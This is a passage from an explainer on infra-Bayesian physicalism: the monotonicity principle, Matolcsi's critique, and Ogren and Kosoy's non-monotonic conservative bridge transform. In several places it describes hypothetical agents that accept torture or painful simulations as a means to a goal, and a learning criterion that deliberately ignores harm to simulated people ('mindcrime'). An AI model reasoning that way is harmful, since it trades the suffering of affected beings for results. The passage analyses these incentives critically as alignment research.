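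An ordinary Bayesian with the same values might also discount the torture in a very large universe. But because it doesn't assume the worst, it would have no reason to expect more hidden copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so it would discount both and still refuse.

The argument has a gap when harm grows without limit, as the square root and the logarithm do. If nothing caps the number of hidden copies, the worst case is infinitely bad whatever the agent does, so the agent can't compare its options. Matolcsi's conclusion therefore holds only if the number of copies is capped or the harm levels off. As Matolcsi notes, dropping the assumption about clones would block the argument, because each new torture would then count in full. IBP can't drop that assumption without major changes, since it doesn't count identical copies at all.

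Kosoy correctly replied that this also requires the agent to allow that any program could be running somewhere. If its hypotheses ruled out torture inside quarks, it would reject the deal. Still, the essay shows that the bridge transform isn't essential, because worst-case reasoning, unlimited ignorance about hidden places and diminishing harm from copies can produce the same result in a much simpler setting. Kosoy's reply defends infra-Bayesianism in general better than it defends IBP, where the bridge transform guarantees that the agent can never rule out that a program is running.

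One reader concluded more broadly that an agent which always assumes the worst would do all kinds of horrible things, because they would still be better than what it assumes would happen otherwise. A reply pointed out that such an agent learns from what it sees. It soon notices that the chair in the room is intact, concludes that something prevents Murphy from breaking it, and so has no reason to break it itself. The problem remains only in places the agent can't observe, but in IBP there are always such places.

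Matolcsi also rejected the argument that a monotone AI would cause little suffering in practice. According to that argument, the AI would rarely create miserable lives because it could use the same resources to create happy ones. This holds when the two compete for resources, but in the ice cream case the suffering is the means to something good. An AI might likewise run a painful experiment or simulation to get the results.

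A discussion under the essay raised another possible incentive. If extra copies of a happy life add little value, an AI trying to maximize value has to create different lives. A reader suggested that it would fill the universe with the best possible lives, then the next best, and so on, perhaps stopping at lives it considered neutral. Matolcsi thought that giving suffering a large enough negative value would probably prevent very bad lives, but that the problem was much harder in infra-Bayesianism because it cannot give anything negative value. A monotone agent regards no life as worse than neutral, so it would have no reason to stop.

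### Pessimism with a neutral point

Another commenter on Matolcsi's essay proposed changing Murphy instead of the values. The commenter saw worst-case reasoning as a way to allow for noise. Random changes to a human body or a city nearly always make it worse, so an agent that doesn't fully understand its surroundings is right to be pessimistic. But some situations are worse than random. On a test with five options per question, guessing scores 20% on average, so someone who deliberately picks wrong answers can improve by guessing. A minefield gets safer if meteorites set off some of the mines. In a world that a hostile power has optimized for suffering, sabotage would probably help.

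The commenter called the alternative "Meso-Bayesianism". It sets the utility of the environment's most disordered state to zero, and Murphy then pulls every outcome, good or terrible, towards zero instead of towards the worst case. In Matolcsi's example, the agent would presumably assume that the unknown insides of quarks are neutral instead of full of torture. The new victim's suffering would then count in full, and the agent would refuse the deal.

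The commenter did not formalize the proposal and admitted to having no idea how it would affect the existing proofs. The proposal would certainly give up the guaranteed minimum that motivates infra-Bayesianism. An agent that counts on bad situations to improve on their own can do worse than it expects in the situations where mistakes do the most harm.

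## 2024 to 2026: new definitions without the constraint

By September 2024, Kosoy had posted a short forum note describing a version of the theory with no monotonicity principle. In the winter of 2024–25, in the review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy named monotonicity as IBP's biggest issue and called the proposed solution "potentially very important". Marcus Ogren worked out the non-monotonic version with proofs in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published on 2 April 2025. Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics.

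The new version broadens the definition of a hypothesis and replaces the bridge transform.

### Hypotheses about running programs

In the 2021 definition, a hypothesis described computations and physics, and the bridge transform added the manifest sets. In the new definitions, a hypothesis is an ultracontribution Θ over pairs (γ, α), with no physical states. In a reply to a reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy had already considered dropping the physical states.

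Ogren calls Θ a computationalist hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

$$\mathrm{supp}\,\Theta\subseteq \mathrm{el}_\Gamma$$

$$\chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma}(s\times \mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma})_*\,\Theta\subseteq\Theta\quad\text{for every } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$$

The first line means that the correct computational universe γ always belongs to the manifest set α. The second applies the bridge transform's rewriting test to Θ itself, so Θ must already allow whatever the rewriting produces.

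In the calculator example, if Θ allows 7 × 9 to be 63 while the manifest set is {63, 42}, it must also allow 7 × 9 to be 42 with the same manifest set. So an agent can't be sure of an answer that nothing in the universe depends on, but it can be sure that the answer is 63 if the manifest set is {63}, because then something has computed it.

Kosoy's note describes two consequences. If the output of a program P determines whether another program Q runs, then P has to run as well. Suppose a server runs Q exactly when P outputs 0, and P can only output 0 or 1. If P didn't run, α would contain universes with each output. Rewriting could then change P's output from 0 to 1 without changing α, so Q would still be running even though P's output was 1. The hypothesis excludes that case, so P must run. (If P has more than two possible outputs, physics only needs to settle whether the output is 0.)

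The other consequence is that if the universe runs a program, it also runs every logically equivalent program. Suppose Θ allows only universes in which P and Q give the same output. Rewriting can make any member of α the correct universe, so P and Q must agree in every member. If all the members give the same output for P, they also give the same output for Q, and vice versa, so the universe runs both programs or neither.

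### From an equality to an inclusion

To see why these hypotheses escape the monotonicity principle, feed Θ into the old bridge transform, using the manifest set in place of the physical state. Kosoy points out that the 2021 framework amounts to requiring

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times2^\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)=\Theta$$

The transform must leave the hypothesis Θ unchanged. The old transform's output is always downward closed in the manifest set, so Θ must be downward closed too.

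The new definition is equivalent to requiring that Θ be supported on el<sub>Γ</sub> and satisfy a weaker condition:

$$(\mathrm{id}_\Gamma\times\mathrm{diag}_{2^\Gamma})_*\,\Theta\subseteq\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$$

Here diag makes a second copy of the manifest set, turning (γ, α) into (γ, α, α). The transform must allow everything in Θ, but it may allow more. The smaller manifest sets are still in Br(Θ), but they no longer have to be in Θ. A hypothesis whose only manifest set is {63, 42} passes the new test but fails the old equality, because the transform adds {63} and {42}.

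Every hypothesis that satisfies the old equality is also a computationalist hypothesis, so the new definition only adds hypotheses. Ogren also proves that intersections, convex hulls and probabilistic mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are computationalist hypotheses. Mixtures matter because an IBP agent spreads its prior over many hypotheses. Ogren takes these results as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

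### The conservative bridge transform

Physical theories don't come with manifest sets, so the agent still needs a way to translate them. Kosoy's replacement is the conservative bridge transform, CBr, and Ogren calls the 2021 version "liberal" to tell them apart. Starting from a hypothesis Ξ over computations and physics, the construction goes as follows:

1. Compute the liberal transform, Br(Ξ).
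2. Keep only its maximal members, Ω<sub>max</sub>. A contribution is maximal if moving some of its mass to larger manifest sets, or adding mass, would always take it outside Br(Ξ).
3. Apply every rewriting s to the maximal members, discarding mass as before. The results form the set Ω.
4. Take the closed convex hull of Ω, and then add every contribution with less mass than one already there.

In symbols, with CH for the closed convex hull:

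$$\Omega=\{\chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma\times\Phi}(s\times\mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\omega \;:\; s:\Gamma\to\Gamma,\ \omega\in\Omega_{\max}\}$$

$$\mathrm{CBr}(\Xi)=\{\omega \;:\; \omega\le\omega'\text{ for some }\omega'\in \mathrm{CH}(\Omega)\}$$

Step 2 removes the monotonicity principle. Step 3 makes the result pass the rewriting test, and step 4 turns it into an ultracontribution. The downward closure in step 4 affects only the amount of mass and doesn't bring back the smaller manifest sets.

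For the switched-off calculator, the liberal transform allows {63}, {42} and {63, 42}. The conservative transform keeps only {63, 42}, so 7 × 9 isn't running. If the screen shows 63, both transforms give {63}. Kosoy's intuitive reading is that a program doesn't run unless Ξ contains a reason why it must.

The earlier example with outcomes A and B changes in the same way. The liberal transform allowed any probability from 0 to 0.6 that the program was not running, while the conservative transform allows only 0.6 among contributions with a total mass of one.

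Ogren proves three main results about the construction. Proposition 2 is that dropping the physical states from CBr(Ξ) always gives a computationalist hypothesis. Proposition 3 is that applying CBr to a computationalist hypothesis, with manifest sets again standing in for physical states, gives back the same hypothesis. The key step in its proof is that the transform can never produce a manifest set larger than the one recorded in the hypothesis. If it did, rewriting could make one of the extra universes correct, which the recorded set rules out. The maximal members are therefore those whose new manifest set equals the recorded one.

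Corollary 1, which follows directly, is that every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of something. This includes hypotheses under which particular programs are definitely not running, which the liberal transform cannot produce.

### The button again

In the example from 2021, program P adds 10 to the loss if it runs, and program Q adds 1 if it doesn't run. A button starts both. Suppose the agent's hypothesis gives no reason for either program to run unless someone starts it.

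| Programs that must run | Worst-case loss, liberal transform | Worst-case loss, conservative transform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 11 | 1 |
| P only | 11 | 11 |
| Q only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With the conservative transform, doing nothing gives a loss of 1 and pressing the button gives a loss of 10, so the agent doesn't press it. If a second button starts only Q, the agent presses that one.

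The loss function no longer has to be monotone either. A selfish agent can prefer an early death to a long life of agony, or average its loss over its copies. An unselfish agent can count a distant world full of misery as bad.

These judgements still depend on which hypotheses the agent holds. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a sealed box might contain either a record of P's output or nothing. The conservative transform allows both cases, because a record would be a reason for P to run. Murphy picks the case with the record, so doing nothing again has a loss of 11, and the agent presses the first button, as it would have under the 2021 definitions.

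But an agent will usually have other hypotheses too. Let w be the prior probability of the hypothesis with the box, and 1 − w that of the hypothesis without it. Doing nothing then has an expected worst-case loss of 1 + 10w, so the agent presses only if w is above 0.9. If P added a million to the loss instead of 10, w would have to be above 0.999999. Making P worse therefore makes the agent more reluctant to press, unlike in 2021.

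### The price: refinement

Kosoy and Appel had warned that keeping only the maximal points would break both of their refinement properties and probably damage learning. The conservative transform starts from the same maximal points, and both properties do fail.

Ogren's counterexample with two computational universes and one physical state shows that narrowing a hypothesis can now add possibilities, contrary to Proposition 2.9. In the table, ⊤ is the hypothesis that allows everything, and Ξ is the narrower hypothesis under which universe 1 is certainly correct.

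| Hypothesis | Pairs (γ, α) under the liberal transform | Pairs under the conservative transform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ⊤ | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Ξ | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

Under the conservative transform, narrowing ⊤ to Ξ produces a new pair. If the loss is 10 when the program runs and 0 when it doesn't, becoming better informed raises the agent's worst-case loss from 0 to 10.

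It may also seem odd that the program runs under Ξ when the single physical state can't record anything. Kosoy and Appel discussed a related puzzle in 2021. Under their definitions, any mathematical fact that a hypothesis assumes counts as physically manifest, so whether a program runs seems to depend on what the agent knows. They suggested that whether it runs might still be objective, since an agent that has learned a fact is part of the universe and its memory physically records that fact. This makes the result for Ξ less strange, but it doesn't justify the agent's confidence under ⊤ that the program isn't running.

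Proposition 2.10, the counterpart for describing physics in finer detail, also fails. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a detailed description of physics has two states, each recording one of the outputs. The conservative transform gives {0} or {1}, so the program runs. Merging the two states into one removes the record and makes the coarse hypothesis the same as ⊤. The conservative transform then gives only {0, 1}, so the program doesn't run under the coarse description, even though the detailed one allows it to.

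A better transform couldn't avoid this, because Proposition 2.10 prevents an agent from ruling out a program based on a coarse description. Kosoy and Appel chose to keep the proposition in 2021, but the new version drops it.

The problem arises only in the translation from physics, when an agent starts with a crude physical theory and treats everything the theory leaves out as absent. If one computationalist hypothesis is a narrower version of another, then by Proposition 3 the conservative transform leaves both unchanged, so the narrower one still allows nothing that the broader one rules out. An agent can therefore be properly ignorant about whether P is running if it starts with a hypothesis that includes both possibilities.

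Whether this spoils learning, as Kosoy and Appel expected, is still open.

### Learning that a program is not running

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle captures something about learning that remains true in the new framework. An agent can learn that a program P is running, but it can't confidently learn that P isn't. If it opens a box and finds a record of P's output, it learns that P is running. An empty box doesn't rule this out, because there may be a record somewhere else.

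This is awkward for an agent that wants to prevent something. Suppose P may be running on a hidden server, and the agent can cut the power to every place where such a server could be. Cutting the power causes a loss of 2 but prevents a loss of 10 if the server exists, so the agent should do it if the probability of a server is above 0.2. But if the server is hidden well enough, the worlds with and without it look the same to the agent however long it searches, so the decision depends on its prior.

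Learning theorists usually want a bound on regret, the difference between the learner's loss and the loss it could have achieved had it known the truth from the start. In this example, an agent that pays has a regret of 2 in the world without a server, and an agent that doesn't pay has a regret of 8 in the world with one. No amount of data lets an agent avoid both. Kosoy therefore expects the asymmetry to limit the provable guarantees for these agents.

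Ogren considers the missing connection to learning theory the biggest gap in IBP now that the monotonicity constraint has been removed. To fill it, researchers would need to define regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, and then prove bounds on it. Ogren regards such bounds as essential for proving that an agent is safe and aligned.

Ogren would also like a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, which might confirm that the conservative transform is the right one or lead to a better one. Several proofs in an earlier application of IBP to quantum mechanics rely on the monotonicity principle, so someone would have to check which results still hold without it.

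### A new name and a criterion for learning

Ogren's post still used the name infra-Bayesian physicalism in April 2025. Kosoy has since renamed the theory Formal Computational Realism, to bring it closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy. Physicalist Superimitation is now called Computational Superimitation. Kosoy compares Formal Computational Realism to ontic structural realism, the view that the world consists of structure rather than things, and to Luciano Floridi's information realism. Kosoy says the theory can count as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless combined with beliefs about computable mathematics.

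Kosoy has also proposed a definition of learning for these agents. The note containing it uses the new kind of hypothesis but the old name, so Kosoy probably wrote it after the repair and before the renaming.

The proposal drops guarantees about learning the physical world, because a single irreversible mistake can make them impossible. The agent instead learns mathematics, meaning what programs output, so its beliefs have two parts. One is a set of hypotheses about mathematics, which the agent learns to choose between. The other is a fixed prior about the physical universe, which gives the possible manifest sets for each computational universe.

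The agent has three modules. During training, a Learner sends programs to a Simulator, which runs them and returns the results. These programs can be thought experiments or rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner then writes a program for a Controller, which interacts with the outside world during deployment. The Learner succeeds if its regret shrinks towards zero as computing resources grow. Kosoy's note defines this goal but doesn't give an algorithm that provably reaches it.

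The loss function has the form

$$l:\mathbb{N}\times 2^\Gamma\to[0,1]$$

The loss is a function of the manifest set α and the computing time spent on training. It no longer takes the correct computational universe γ as an argument, but the agent can still care about what running programs output, since α determines those outputs. Kosoy doesn't require the loss to be monotone, so it can rise when a harmful program starts running.

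The one deliberate exception is that the criterion ignores the side effects of whatever the Simulator runs, including any harm to people inside the simulations, which AI researchers call "mindcrime". Kosoy's reason is that learning requires unlimited experimentation, and an agent held responsible for every experiment usually couldn't experiment freely.

This is in tension with a benefit Ogren sees in the theory. Ogren describes an agent that wants to know how a person would react to something terrible. The agent could use rough heuristics to narrow down the answer without running the full computation, which would avoid creating the experience in question. But Ogren acknowledges that fear of mindcrime might interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent could disregard it on a single trusted computer.

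Kosoy gives three reasons to worry less about the ignored side effects. The Learner can't observe the outside world during training, so nothing inside the Simulator is likely to work out how to attack it. The criterion does count the effects of the program that the Controller runs. The agent might also be able to modify itself to be safer. The first two reasons don't help a simulated person who suffers during training, and the third helps only if the agent changes how it trains. An agent built to this criterion could refuse to press the button that starts P and still run P in its Simulator to find out what P outputs.
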